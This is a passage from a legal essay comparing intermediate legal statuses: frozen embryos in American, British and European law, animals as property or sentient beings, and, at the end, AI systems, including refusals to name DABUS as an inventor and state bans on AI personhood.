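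### Louisiana's juridical person

Louisiana went well beyond special respect in 1986 by making the IVF embryo a juridical person, a category that also includes companies, until it was implanted in a womb. Under the statute, an embryo could sue and be sued, and was not the property of the clinic, the doctor or the couple. The statute also banned the sale and intentional destruction of embryos. Couples who did not want their embryos had to let someone else adopt them, and courts had to settle disputes in the embryo's best interest. A judge could appoint a curator to protect the embryo's rights, though only at the request of the patients, their heirs or the doctors.

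Unlike the status clauses for animals, this one came with rules that could override the wishes of both partners. But the legislators made the embryo's capacity to sue much less useful by giving clinics and doctors who acted in good faith immunity from suits brought on its behalf. In 2016 a trustee sued in Louisiana in the names of two embryos that the actress Sofía Vergara had created with a former fiancé. A federal judge dismissed the case because Vergara had too little connection with the state.

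*Kenneth L. Harper versus Lauren T. Harper* (Louisiana Court of Appeal, 2024) concerned two embryos that a Louisiana couple had stored at a clinic in Dallas. They had signed a form there giving the embryos to Lauren if they divorced. Kenneth asked a Louisiana court for custody, and the court refused to hear his claim. A hearing officer had reasoned that the embryos were juridical persons located in Texas.

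The appeal judges reversed the decision. They were puzzled by a statute under which it "appears no one is the owner" of an embryo, but saw that it also preserved the couple's rights as parents. They reasoned that some court had to settle those rights, and that the one that had handled the divorce and the custody of the couple's two children could do so. Personhood had first kept the dispute out of court, and the judges solved that problem by relying on the parents' rights, but nobody represented the embryos. One of the three judges added that Texas law should govern the outcome, which would probably mean enforcing the form.

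### Alabama's wrongful death ruling

In December 2020 a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, wandered through an unsecured door into a fertility clinic, opened a freezer and picked up several embryos. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the embryos fell to the floor. Three couples sued the clinic and the hospital.

The trial court held that the embryos were not children, so the couples could not claim under Alabama's law on the wrongful death of a minor. They could not recover the embryos' value through an ordinary negligence claim either, because Alabama does not allow compensation for the loss of human life. The court thus treated the embryos as human life only when doing so defeated a claim. The couples also could not claim for distress, because they had not been in physical danger themselves, a rule that also defeats many claims over the deaths of pets. Only one couple kept any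 claims, for breach of contract and bailment.

The couples appealed, and the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on 16 February 2024 in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (2024). The wrongful death law dates from 1872 and lets parents claim punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer rather than compensate for the loss. The court had decided in 2011 that the law covers a fetus at any stage of pregnancy, and nobody asked the judges to reconsider that. The clinic argued only for an exception for embryos outside the womb. Justice Jay Mitchell, writing for the majority, found no such exception in the text. He added that a 2018 amendment to the state constitution, which declares a policy of protecting unborn children, would require judges to resolve any doubt in the embryos' favour.

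Justice Greg Cook, dissenting, argued that nobody in 1872 would have understood "minor child" to include the unborn, and that a 2018 amendment could not change what the words had meant. His point about 1872 is serious, but it is an objection to the 2011 decision. Once a court accepts that an embryo in the womb is a child, it is hard to explain why a frozen one is not.

The ruling interpreted one civil statute, but three of Alabama's IVF providers stopped treatment within days. Clinics routinely lose embryos in thawing and failed transfers, and many discard those that patients no longer want. Doctors could not tell which of these losses might now lead to a lawsuit or even a prosecution. As with the lobsters, recognising a status had changed what an older rule covered, but this time the rule threatened an industry that most people wanted to keep. Will cites a survey in which 59% of Americans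 who believe that life begins at conception still considered access to IVF a good thing.

### Immunity instead of a new status

Alabama's governor signed an immunity law on 6 March 2024, less than three weeks after the ruling. It protects IVF providers from civil claims and prosecution over the "damage or death of an embryo", as WBHM's *Two Alabama IVF providers resume treatment under new law* reported. Republican legislators avoided proposals that would have defined the embryo's status, according to Fortune (2024). Two of the three providers said they would resume treatment. The hospital in Mobile said it would stop offering IVF at the end of the year because of the risk of lawsuits.

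The couples asked a judge to strike down the new law (ABC News' *Couples ask judge to find Alabama law that provides legal immunity*). Two of the couples dropped their claims, and Law & Crime reported that they had settled. In October 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the clinic's appeal in the remaining couple's case (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). That couple dropped their claims in December, so the litigation ended without a verdict. The interpretation that embryos are children still stands in Alabama, but parents can hardly use it against a clinic.

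Patients in Alabama can still sue the manufacturer of faulty equipment, but for no more than the cost of an IVF cycle, as the law firm Sidley (2024) explains. If the San Francisco tank had failed in Alabama after March 2024, the patients would have recovered far less than their $15 million, even though embryos are legally children in Alabama and not in California.

Will expects further regulation in states that treat embryos as persons, and suggests that lawmakers borrow the doctrine of double effect, which holds that an act with a good aim can be permissible despite a foreseen but unintended harm, provided the good is in proportion to the harm. Doctors rely on it when they give dying patients painkillers that may shorten their lives. It could justify thawing an embryo that may not survive, since the aim is a pregnancy. It would be much harder to apply to discarding healthy embryos, because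 their loss is the purpose of the act.

Louisiana has kept that distinction. In 2025 its legislators rewrote the 1986 statute to avoid a crisis like Alabama's (Lincoln Daily News' *Louisiana bill that gives legal protections to IVF providers* (2025)), and the new version took effect on 1 August without the governor's signature. Providers now face prosecution only for criminal negligence or intent, and civil claims against qualified providers must follow the state's medical malpractice procedure. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 156* (2025), the embryo remains a juridical person that can sue and that nobody can own. The bill removes the phrase "biological human being" and the provision for a curator, and gives the intended parents express control over the embryo.

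Louisiana courts now give priority to couples' agreements in disputes, much as New York courts do, but a clause providing for an embryo's intentional destruction is void. If a couple has no agreement, the court must still decide in the embryo's best interest. The Davises had no agreement, so a Louisiana court would probably have let Mary Sue give their embryos to another couple over Junior's objection.

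## The special status of the embryo in British law

When British couples disagree over frozen embryos, judges rarely need to devise a test, because the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 provides one. A clinic needs written consent from both partners to create and store an embryo, and either partner can withdraw consent at any time until implantation. The Act grew out of a government report that sought a status for the embryo between that of a person and that of ordinary human tissue, as the judges in *Davis v. Davis* did a few years later.

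### The Warnock committee

The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Public excitement soon turned into unease, partly because the treatment left spare embryos that scientists wanted to study. In July 1982 the government asked a committee of sixteen people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend a policy. It reported two years later.

Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field sent the committee evidence, as did 695 members of the public. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence*, analysed the organisations' submissions, which she had read in 2005. The House of Commons Library had mislaid most of them by 2014. Of the 97 submissions on embryo research, 33 supported it, 36 opposed it and 28 took no clear position. The opponents were not all religious. The law faculty at Southampton wanted a ban, and the Royal College of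 General Practitioners objected that an embryo cannot consent.

The committee asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo", without trying to settle when life or personhood begins. All the members agreed that the embryo should have "some protection in law". Most thought this protection could give way to useful research within strict limits. Three dissented, writing that it was wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it.

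The majority's view was close to what lawyers call the gradualist approach, which holds that an embryo's value grows between conception and birth. Only the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis had clearly expressed this approach in its evidence. A Commons committee still considered it the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution in 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

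People who wanted much stricter rules could also accept the report's statement of principle. In November 1984, petitioners from Kent welcomed its sentence that the embryo's status should be "enshrined in legislation" (Hansard (1984)). Others who petitioned in similar terms would have made an exception only for procedures done solely for the embryo's benefit.

The philosopher John Harris called the committee's approach an evasion, arguing that nobody can say how to treat an embryo without first saying what it is. Warnock later replied that "our task was not to utter and publish morally profound propositions" but to advise ministers on legislation. Harris has a point if we read the report as philosophy. But Hammond-Browning doubts that the committee would have finished if it had needed to agree on the embryo's moral status. She adds that either extreme would have undermined the Abortion Act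 1967, since full status from fertilisation would rule out most abortions and no status before birth would leave no reason for a time limit.

### Why 14 days

The committee considered ending research on day 5, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, or on day 11, when it has finished. Two Scottish medical bodies had suggested 21 days. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed day 14 (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*). At about that time the primitive streak appears, a structure that marks the start of the body's basic layout, and after that point an embryo can no longer split into twins. McLaren said that if she had to choose a stage and say "This is when I began being me", she would choose this one. The sixteen members took the decision on 9 November 1983 (Franklin, 2019, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*).

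An American government board had proposed the 14-day limit in 1979, and Britain's Medical Research Council already recommended it. Warnock also liked its simplicity, because a regulator has to check laboratory records and, as she put it, "everyone can count up to 14" (BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026)).

Harris objected that the primitive streak makes no difference to an embryo's potential. An embryo at day 13 can develop into a human being, as it can at day 15, and the streak only shows how many human beings it might become. His objection exposes a mismatch in the report, which based the embryo's special status on its potential, present from the start, but based the research limit on individuality, which comes later. Someone who cares only about potential therefore has no reason to accept a limit at day 14. The limit makes more sense as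 a compromise between people who wanted no research and people who wanted no limit.

The compromise did not look successful at first. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned experiments on IVF embryos. The bill never became law, and over the next five years scientists campaigned together while their religious opponents divided. The prospect of a regulator also helped the compromise gain support. The Royal College of General Practitioners dropped its opposition after the report came out. Its 12,000 members disagreed about embryos but agreed that a licensing authority should deal with the ethical questions as they arose.

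### The rules in the 1990 Act

The Act never uses the phrase "special status", as Peter Thompson, chief executive of Britain's fertility regulator, pointed out in a speech on the report's fortieth anniversary (Thompson, in *The Embryo and the Regulator*). It uses the word "embryo" about 300 times. Parliament left out the status clause but enacted the rules attached to it.

The Act makes it a crime to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten for keeping an embryo past the research limit, which is day 14 or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grants the licences, inspects clinics and laboratories, and collects data from them. It can license research only for purposes listed in the Act, and only if the project needs human embryos. Clinics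 may test embryos to avoid serious inherited illness.

Thompson describes the result as a system in which every embryo counts and someone must account for it. That person must keep records and obtain permission, but the duty does not oblige anyone to keep an embryo alive.

Parliament has loosened some of the rules since 1990. Clinics could once store embryos for only ten years, but can now store them for up to 55 if the patients renew their consent every ten years. In 2008 Parliament allowed research on embryos that combine human and animal material, which Thompson calls a scientific dead end. Since 2015 clinics have been able to alter embryos to prevent mothers from passing on serious mitochondrial disease.

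The main difference from the Human Tissue Act 2004 is the time limit. A medical school may keep a donated body for as long as the donor allowed, but a scientist may not grow an embryo beyond 14 days, even with consent.

### Natallie Evans's embryos

In 2001 doctors found tumours in Natallie Evans's ovaries. Before surgeons removed her ovaries, she and her partner, Howard Johnston, had IVF and froze six embryos, which were her only chance of having a child genetically related to her. The couple separated the following year, and he withdrew his consent. Under the Act the clinic could no longer let her use the embryos or continue to store them.

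Evans argued in the English courts that a man who conceives a child through intercourse cannot change his mind afterwards. She also invoked promissory estoppel, a rule that can stop people from going back on a promise that someone else has relied on. She lost because the Court of Appeal held that Parliament had intended both partners' consent to continue until implantation. She then turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which told the British government to keep the embryos safe until its final decision (Progress Educational Trust's *European court rules against Natallie Evans in frozen embryo case*).

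In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), Evans relied on the embryos' right to life and her own right to respect for private and family life. In March 2006 the first panel of judges at the European Court of Human Rights rejected the right-to-life claim unanimously and her own claim by five votes to two. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, also ruled against her in April 2007. European countries did not agree on when the right to life begins, so the judges looked to British law, which gives embryos no such right (Global Health and Human Rights Database). They also accepted that Parliament could choose a clear rule that applied to everyone, despite its severe effect on Evans's private life.

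An embryo has a special status, but it must still be destroyed if one person objects to its use. The University of Exeter's *Dignity & Democracy* (2026) defends this consent rule, arguing that it protects the dignity of each partner, who should be free to decide whether to become a genetic parent. On this view, the embryos could never belong to Evans alone.

This explains why Johnston could prevent a pregnancy, but not why the embryos had to perish, since keeping them frozen would also have prevented him from becoming a father. The table applies some of the American rules to the same facts, assuming the couple had made no binding agreement.

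| Rule | Probable fate of the embryos |
|---|---|
| Britain: both must consent to storage and use | Destruction |
| Iowa: both must consent to use or destruction | Storage, with Evans paying the fees |
| Tennessee: the court balances the partners' interests | Perhaps use by Evans, who had no other way to have a genetic child |
| Louisiana: the embryo's best interest | Use by Evans, or by another couple |

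Parliament's choice to give each partner a veto, instead of having a judge balance their interests, decided the case. The embryo's intermediate status cannot have decided it, because Tennessee gave embryos much the same status as the Warnock Report did, and Tennessee's test might well have produced the opposite result.

Parliament later softened the rule slightly. If one partner withdraws consent to storage, the clinic can now keep the embryos for up to a year while the couple try to agree. If they still disagree after that year, the clinic must let the embryos perish.

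The 14-day rule also makes destruction compulsory, because a laboratory that has cultured an embryo to the limit must end the experiment, and no research embryo may be placed in a womb. British law mostly protects embryos from certain uses, such as unlicensed experiments or treatment that one of the genetic parents has rejected, and gives them almost no protection from being destroyed. The three dissenting members of the Warnock committee would have called this the wrong way round. The majority thought the embryo mattered too much for scientists to use it as they liked, but not enough for anyone to have a duty to give it a chance of life.

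### Donated embryos and thawed sperm

Adelina Parrillo, an Italian woman, had the opposite problem. She and her partner had IVF in 2002 and stored five embryos. He died before they could use them, and she decided against a pregnancy. She wanted to donate the embryos to research, but a 2004 Italian law banned research that destroys embryos. The same law treats the embryo as a subject of law, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *European Court of Human Rights*.

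She complained that Italy had interfered with her private life and her property. In August 2015 the Grand Chamber ruled by sixteen votes to one that the ban did not violate her right to respect for private life (European Court of Human Rights' *Banning a woman from donating embryos obtained from in vitro fertilisation* (2015)). The judges agreed that the right applied, because the embryos carried her genetic material and were therefore part of her identity, but they gave Italy wide discretion on such a sensitive question. They dismissed the property claim because human embryos cannot be reduced to possessions.

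That holding gave the embryos no rights, and it left Parrillo without the choice she wanted. Italian law also forbids destroying embryos, so hers would stay frozen indefinitely. The European court has therefore accepted both a British law that required embryos to be destroyed and an Italian law that prevented it. Its judgments set few limits on what a country may do with an intermediate status.

Six cancer patients in Bristol eventually benefited from being treated as owners of their sperm. They had stored it at a hospital before chemotherapy, which can make men infertile. An equipment fault let the samples thaw, and the men sued for the distress or psychiatric harm they said they had suffered. According to Quigley's commentary on the case, the trial judge rejected the claims because he thought losing the sperm was neither a personal injury nor damage to the men's property.

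In *Jonathan Yearworth and others v North Bristol NHS Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal agreed that sperm outside the body was no longer part of a man's person, but held that he owned it for the purposes of a negligence claim. The court supported this with the 1990 Act, which requires a man's consent before anyone stores or uses his sperm. The Act did not let the men demand any particular use of their sperm, but they could always refuse one, and nobody else had comparable rights.

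The judges also found a bailment, as an American judge had in the case of the Yorks' frozen embryo. They had raised this possibility themselves. The hospital had in effect promised the men peace of mind about their chance of having children, so they could claim for distress in bailment as well, despite the usual rule for property. The case therefore helps those who, like Burton, want to treat human remains as property, though fertility clinics are more likely to have promised to look after what they hold than people carrying out prison autopsies.

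The same reasoning might cover embryos. The Act gives each partner a veto over them, much like the control that persuaded the judges in the Bristol case, so a couple might count as joint owners when a clinic's freezer fails. *Parrillo* does not entirely rule this out, because it concerned the meaning of "possessions" in a human rights treaty, and national law could still let a couple sue a careless clinic. The property label helped the Bristol men because their complaint was about someone else's mistake, but it would not have helped Evans, whose former partner had as good a claim to the embryos as she did.

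### Twenty-eight days, or thirty

For its first 25 years the 14-day limit hardly restricted scientists, since nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that the British team had to stop to comply with the law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, says that laboratories now destroy embryos on day 14 because of the law, not technical limits.

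In November 2024 the HFEA decided to recommend extending the limit on culturing embryos to 28 days. Each project would have to justify its own time limit to a licence committee and keep to the shortest period that would answer its question. The regulator hopes that research on the third and fourth weeks will explain early miscarriages and show how some congenital diseases begin. Thompson also reported that the regulator considered longer research consistent with the embryo's special status, because it was ethical to learn as much as possible from every "precious" embryo.

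The petitioners of 1984 drew the opposite conclusion from the same idea. They took the embryo's importance as a reason to leave it alone, while the regulator takes it as a reason not to waste it. Nobody has defined the status, so both readings are possible and Parliament cannot use the phrase to choose a limit.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) published its own review and proposed a maximum of 30 days. The two additional days would give scientists more scope to study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. As in the regulator's plan, each project beyond day 14 would have its own limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. A citizens' summit of about 110 people helped shape the safeguards.

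The ethicist Anna Smajdor criticised the proposal the same day, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She wondered whether the 14-day rule had ever been a moral constraint, since it banned something scientists could not yet do, and they began calling for an extension once they could. She also noted that the public learns about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from it. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomed the proposal, saying that little is known about the period when the body's pattern and first organs form.

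Smajdor's history is accurate, but scientists have obeyed the rule since it began to restrict their research. Cavaliere makes the stronger argument against extending the limit. She values it because it is a compromise, in which people who object to all embryo research have had to tolerate some of it in return for a firm boundary. Moving the boundary as soon as scientists reach it could make the next one less credible. However, even the HFEA's critics would find a project-by-project system stricter than simply extending the limit from 14 days to 30.

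The regulator cites evidence that most people would accept an extension if regulation remained strict, while the campaign group Right To Life UK points to overwhelming opposition among those who answered the HFEA's consultation. People with strong objections are the most likely to answer consultations, so surveys are probably the better guide to public opinion.

Only Parliament can change the limit. It would also have to remove or rewrite the reference to the primitive streak, which would otherwise still stop research at about day 14 (Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA first asked for wider reform of the Act in 2023, and PoliticsHome later published a complaint that ministers had not formally replied.

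### Embryos without fertilisation

Scientists can now grow clusters of stem cells that imitate the early development of an embryo. These stem-cell-based embryo models need neither an egg nor sperm, and the 1990 Act does not explicitly regulate them. Thompson calls the Act's definition of an embryo vague and "arguably inadequate".

In 2024 the research network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice for work on embryo models. The Nuffield Council supports it as a first step but thinks it may not be enough in the long run, because models could become more like real embryos or even develop the capacity to feel pain. A model able to suffer would then have less legal protection than a newly fertilised egg, which cannot suffer.

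The council rejects the simplest solution, which is to count the models as embryos so that all the existing rules apply. It considers this disproportionate and cites Australia, where a similar reading of the law has effectively halted the research. Alabama's fertility clinics had comparable trouble when the state's highest court decided in *LePage* that frozen embryos were children. In both places, lawyers put something new into an old category, which made it subject to rules that nobody had designed for it.

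The council instead wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban implanting a model in a person or animal for reproduction, and let regulators test lighter rules on a small scale. Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for the research in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (described in Starr, 2026). The framework starts from the question of which features of the models matter morally. The Warnock committee could mostly avoid that question in 1984 because everyone knew which cells it was discussing.

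## What the reforms have in common and where they differ

Britain's embryo law sets detailed rules without a clause on the embryo's legal status. The Dutch civil code has a clause on the legal status of animals but no accompanying rules. Most of the other reforms combine a status clause with rules in some way.

| Entity | Status clause | Attached rules | Who can enforce | Remedy | Observed change |
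|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, German Civil Code (1990) | Not things | Vets' bills, seizure of pets | Owners | Compensation, release from seizure | Awards far above market value |
| Animals, Dutch Civil Code | Not things | None in private law | Nobody | None | None found in rulings on damages or seizure |
| Animals, German constitution (2002) | Protected by the state | A general duty on the state | Governments, a quarter of the Bundestag | Removal of an unlawful regulation | Cage rules struck down in 2010 |
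| Animals, UK Sentience Act (2022) | Sentient beings, by implication | Committee reports, ministers' replies | Parliament, in practice | A written reply | Ministers came out against boiling lobsters alive |
| Pets, Spain (2022) | Living beings with sensitivity | Care after separation, compensation for grief | Spouses, owners, household members | Orders on care, moral damages | Hard to measure |
| Pets, American divorce laws | None | Judges may or must consider welfare | Spouses | Award of the pet | Hard to measure |
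| Corpses, American courts | Quasi-property | Right to possess and bury | Next of kin | Damages for distress, return | Relatives can sue |
| Human tissue, UK (2004) | None | Consent, licences | Regulator, prosecutors | Licence conditions, prison | Regular inspections |
| Native American remains (1990) | None | Lists, consultation, return | Tribes, descendants, the government | Court orders, penalties | Nearly 60% of reported individuals returned |
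| Embryos, Tennessee (1992) | Special respect | None | Former partners | A decision on use | Embryos not treated as children |
| Embryos, UK (1990) | None | Consent, licences, 14-day limit | Regulator, prosecutors, either partner | Prison, refusal of use | Scientists stop at day 14 |
| Embryos, Louisiana (1986, rewritten 2025) | Juridical person | No intentional destruction | Prosecutors, the couple | Punishment, a decision on use | Couples cannot agree to destruction |

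Mortuary inspections, the return of Native American remains and the 14-day limit on embryo research are among the clearest changes in the table, and all of them came from statutes without a status clause. This does not prove that clauses are useless, because legislators may settle for a declaration when they cannot agree on specific rules such as licences and deadlines. Comparing places that share a clause but have different rules would be a better test, though none of the available comparisons is clean.

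### What the comparisons allow

Germany and the Netherlands share a clause, but only Germany added rules on vets' bills and debt. For debt, the comparison strongly suggests that the added rules made the difference, because the Dutch clause alone did not protect pets from their owners' creditors when Bernet Kempers wrote in 2021.

The comparison is much weaker on vets' bills, because a Dutch judge had awarded the full cost of treating a cat before the Netherlands had a clause. Favre (2010), in *Living Property*, cites a similar American case. An Illinois trial judge valued a pet dog at $200 after another dog attacked it. In 2008 an appeal court held that the dog was worth at least the $4,782.72 its owners had spent on treatment, although American law classes dogs as personal property. The German rule makes such awards secure, but judges can make them without it.

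Poland's experience suggests that a clause declaring animals not to be things can have some effect by itself. Its Animal Protection Act of 1997 opens by stating that an animal, as a living creature capable of suffering, is not a thing, and that people owe it respect, care and protection. In *Foundations of Animal Law*, Tomasz Pietrzykowski (2023) reports that administrative courts use this sentence to interpret other provisions. In 2011 the Supreme Administrative Court held that judges applying a civil law rule to an animal must consider whether to interpret the rule differently because the animal is alive. *From Legal Protection Towards Animal Rights* (2022) also finds elements of a "fairly progressive approach" in these courts.

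Despite the clause, Poland's Supreme Court, which hears criminal appeals, ruled in 2014 that the victim of cruelty to a domestic or farm animal is primarily the animal's owner or possessor. Pietrzykowski objects that the offender is very often the owner, and that the Act protects vertebrates nobody owns. His reading seems better, but the clause did not oblige the judges to adopt it. The administrative rulings he quotes are mainly general statements, so it is hard to know which cases would have ended differently without the clause.

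All the Belgian rulings that Bernet Kempers discusses date from before the clause took effect in September 2021, so they don't allow a comparison of the country before and after its reform. They show that judges could be generous without the clause. In the 2019 dispute over visits to two dogs, the Antwerp court even reasoned from rule to status, citing the exemption of pets from seizure as a reason for calling them "quasi-goods". If Belgian rulings have become more generous since 2021, the clause may not be the reason, because attitudes were already changing.

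The American embryo cases are stronger evidence that the label does not determine the test, since the courts faced much the same dispute and had read each other's opinions. Colorado and Missouri both call embryos a special kind of marital property, but Colorado weighs the partners' interests, as Tennessee does, and Missouri does not.

There are only a few such cases, and the labels are similar, since the Missouri judges also spoke of special respect. Labels that differ more do make a difference. Alabama's clinics were affected when the state's highest court classed frozen embryos as children.

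### Whose interests the rules protect

In most rows of the table, the people who can enforce a rule are those whose feelings or plans it protects. Owners claim the vet's bill, relatives claim for distress, and former partners argue over whether one of them will become a parent. In *Not Quite Property, Not Quite Persons*, Angela Fernandez describes how the legal scholar Ani Satz applies "interest convergence" to animals. The term comes from Derrick Bell's work on race and means that a dominant group protects a subordinate one only when their interests align. Satz calls the result "legal gerrymandering for human interest".

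Taimie Bryant, whom Fernandez also cites, sees less of a problem. Authorities may build wildlife corridors mainly to prevent car accidents, but the animals still get across the road, and the corridors strengthen the idea that animals deserve protection. The same could be true of rules on a separating couple's dog, but hardly of damages for a dog's death.

Some rules do protect an entity from the people closest to it. An owner can be guilty of cruelty to his own dog. British couples cannot consent to research on their embryo after day 14, and Louisiana couples cannot agree to have theirs destroyed. The state enforces all these rules, so they do not depend on a private claimant who might waive them.

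### Profitable uses

Protection tends to be weakest where people profit from an entity. Polish law did not restrict the killing of animals until an Act of 1997 banned it, and the exceptions now include slaughter, fishing and hunting. Pietrzykowski concludes that animal life has only very weak protection. *Chattel or Child* notes that welfare law is stricter about companion animals than about others. Germany's rule on debt protects pets kept at home but not dairy herds.

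The American lawyer Gary Francione, who wants to end all use of animals, offers an explanation in *A Response to Adam Roberts*. Cruelty laws require judges to balance human and animal interests, but only the humans have rights, including the right to use their property. He argues that judges therefore ask whether pain is part of a lawful activity and whether owners customarily inflict it, rather than whether it is morally necessary. A farmer may castrate and dehorn cattle without anaesthetic because this makes them easier to use as food, but may not let them starve for no reason, because that would only waste them.

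The German rulings on male chicks and the British position on lobsters go against this pattern, since killing the chicks saved hatcheries money and boiling lobsters was ordinary kitchen practice. In both cases, however, a substitute was available or nearly available. Reforms can restrict profitable uses, but they seem to do so most easily when the replacement is cheap.

Money is not the only motive that outweighs protection. In the case of the Bremen macaques, it was science.

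### Enforcers and wording

British mortuary inspections came from a regulator, and the return of Native American remains came from organised claimants. Neither resulted from a change in the legal status of a corpse. In Poland, the 1997 Act lets animal organisations exercise the victim's rights in criminal trials. On the prevailing view, they act on behalf of the owner and the animal has no status in the case, but they can still take part.

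An enforcer also needs a definite duty to enforce. In 1985 the US Congress told the Department of Agriculture to set standards for the exercise of laboratory dogs and the psychological well-being of primates. After researchers had fought its proposals for six years, the department left the details to each laboratory's veterinarian. In Francione's view, this destroyed what little Congress had achieved. Animal welfare associations can sue in several German states but rarely do.

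A change in legal status sometimes helps people enforce protections in court. It removed a particular obstacle for the daughter in Rhode Island, once a judge had called her father's body quasi-property, and for the lobster campaigners, who like her were already prepared to go to court. Where nobody was prepared to do so, as with unclaimed bodies in Maryland, it is hard to see how a better label would have helped.

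### Whether animals must stop being property

Francione concludes that welfare reform cannot work while animals remain property, because the balancing of interests will "invariably" favour their owners. He was replying to Adam Roberts, a lobbyist who believed that welfare laws could stop the worst cruelty immediately and eventually lead to abolition. Francione finds no evidence that larger cages lead to abolition. Germany's record supports him on this, since it has regulated hens' cages for more than 25 years without questioning whether farmers may keep hens. But "invariably" is too strong, because German hatcheries lost the right to kill chicks they owned.

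The history of dogs also counts against treating property status as the main cause. Favre explains that the old common law did not fully recognise dogs as property, so an owner could not call the police if someone stole or killed her dog. This lasted into the early twentieth century in parts of the United States, where cruelty laws protected dogs before property law did. Lacking full property status had not made dogs any safer, and corpses, which nobody owns, fare worst when no relative claims them. Francione could reply that animals need a right not to be used, as well as an end to ownership. This is consistent, but it makes the new right more important than the change of legal category.

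Chiesa, in *Animal Rights Unraveled*, goes further and argues that abolitionism collapses into the welfare position it opposes.

Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, wants to keep animals as property and improve the law around them. *Animals as More Than “Mere Things,” But Still Property* (Cupp, 2016) rejects both personhood and a fourth category of property beside land, personal belongings and intellectual property. Cupp wants courts and legislatures to stress that animals are a distinctive kind of personal belonging because they can feel pain or distress, and he prefers to speak of human responsibility instead of animal rights. He warns that the welfare approach must evolve or slowly die. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said animals deserve exactly the same rights as humans to be free from harm and exploitation rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015.

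The best evidence for Cupp's position is the change in American cruelty law. In the mid-1990s only a few states treated severe cruelty as a felony. By 2014, when South Dakota became the last to do so, all fifty did, and none had changed the legal status of animals to get there. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes the related point that the law can protect an animal's welfare while still classing it as an object. However, felony laws do not meet Francione's objection if judges continue to treat customary farming practices as necessary.

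Cupp also expects better descriptions of animals to lead to better treatment, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Dutch clause seems to have changed little, while a Brooklyn judge used New York's laws on pet trusts and divorce to support a claim for grief over a dog. Cupp worries that calling animals "sentient" might imply new legal obligations, and the lobster case suggests that it sometimes can.

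### New categories

Favre, a law professor at Michigan State University, proposes the fourth category that Cupp rejects, "living property". Owners could still keep and use their animals, but the animals would have rights of their own, some weak and some strong, which courts would weigh against human interests. He argues that the law has already begun to do this through cruelty statutes and trusts for pets. Spain's rule on separation, which detaches a pet's care from its ownership, fits his theory well. The category itself has made less progress, and Favre (2025), in *Living property*, still counts only three existing categories. The record gives more support to his proposal of standing for animals than to the new name.

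Fernandez, who teaches law at the University of Toronto, would call animals both quasi-property and quasi-persons. She presents this as a temporary compromise that judges might accept now, because many hear "human being" when a lawyer says "person". She admits that "quasi" may remind Americans of the compromise that counted a slave as three-fifths of a person. Her best precedent is the corpse, because quasi-property status gave relatives a claim they had lacked before. But the term has no fixed set of rights attached, as its use for embryos in Texas showed, so legislators would still have to list them.

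Pietrzykowski argues that animals should become "non-personal subjects of law" with one strong right, to have their basic interests taken into account in any decision that significantly affects their lives. Those interests could be overridden, but only if the harm was proportionate to the competing reasons. The animals' representatives could ask an independent court to review the decision. The German cage ruling of 2010 comes closest to showing that this could work, because the court enforced a duty to consult animal protection experts. The British committee shows that consideration achieves little when no court can enforce it.

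The constitution of Poland, Pietrzykowski's own country, is a further obstacle. It protects property but has no clause on animals, so human interests are likely to prevail in a conflict, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional protection of property and dereification of animals*. Pietrzykowski accepts that his proposal would require constitutional change.

In *Once people, now objects?*, Marie-Sophie De Clippele (2026) starts from human remains and replaces the division between persons and things with a continuum, on which a corpse could count as a "thing-person" or as heritage that a community holds in common. She suggests that the same vocabulary could be used for animals, nature and artificial intelligence. The table partly supports her, because hardly any two entities in it have the same combination of protections.

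An entity's position on a continuum between property and persons predicts very little about what the law will require. The Warnock committee and the Tennessee court placed the embryo at roughly the same point, yet Natallie Evans's case might have had opposite outcomes under the two resulting sets of rules. A continuum also cannot represent an entity that has strong protection in one respect and almost none in another, as the embryo does in British law.

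## Laws and proposals on an intermediate status for AI

De Clippele's continuum could include AI, but the law still puts AI systems at the property end. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, they count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a car or the owner of a dog. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing 2026) reports that Australia, Britain, the United States, the EU and Switzerland refused to accept an AI system called DABUS as an inventor, because under patent law only a human being can be one.

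Some American states have gone further and tried to make sure that AI systems never become persons.

### Four state bans

In 2022, Idaho became the first US state to ban legal personhood for AI. Its ban, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, also covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota followed in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported, and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's ban became law on 28 April 2026, after passing by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy.

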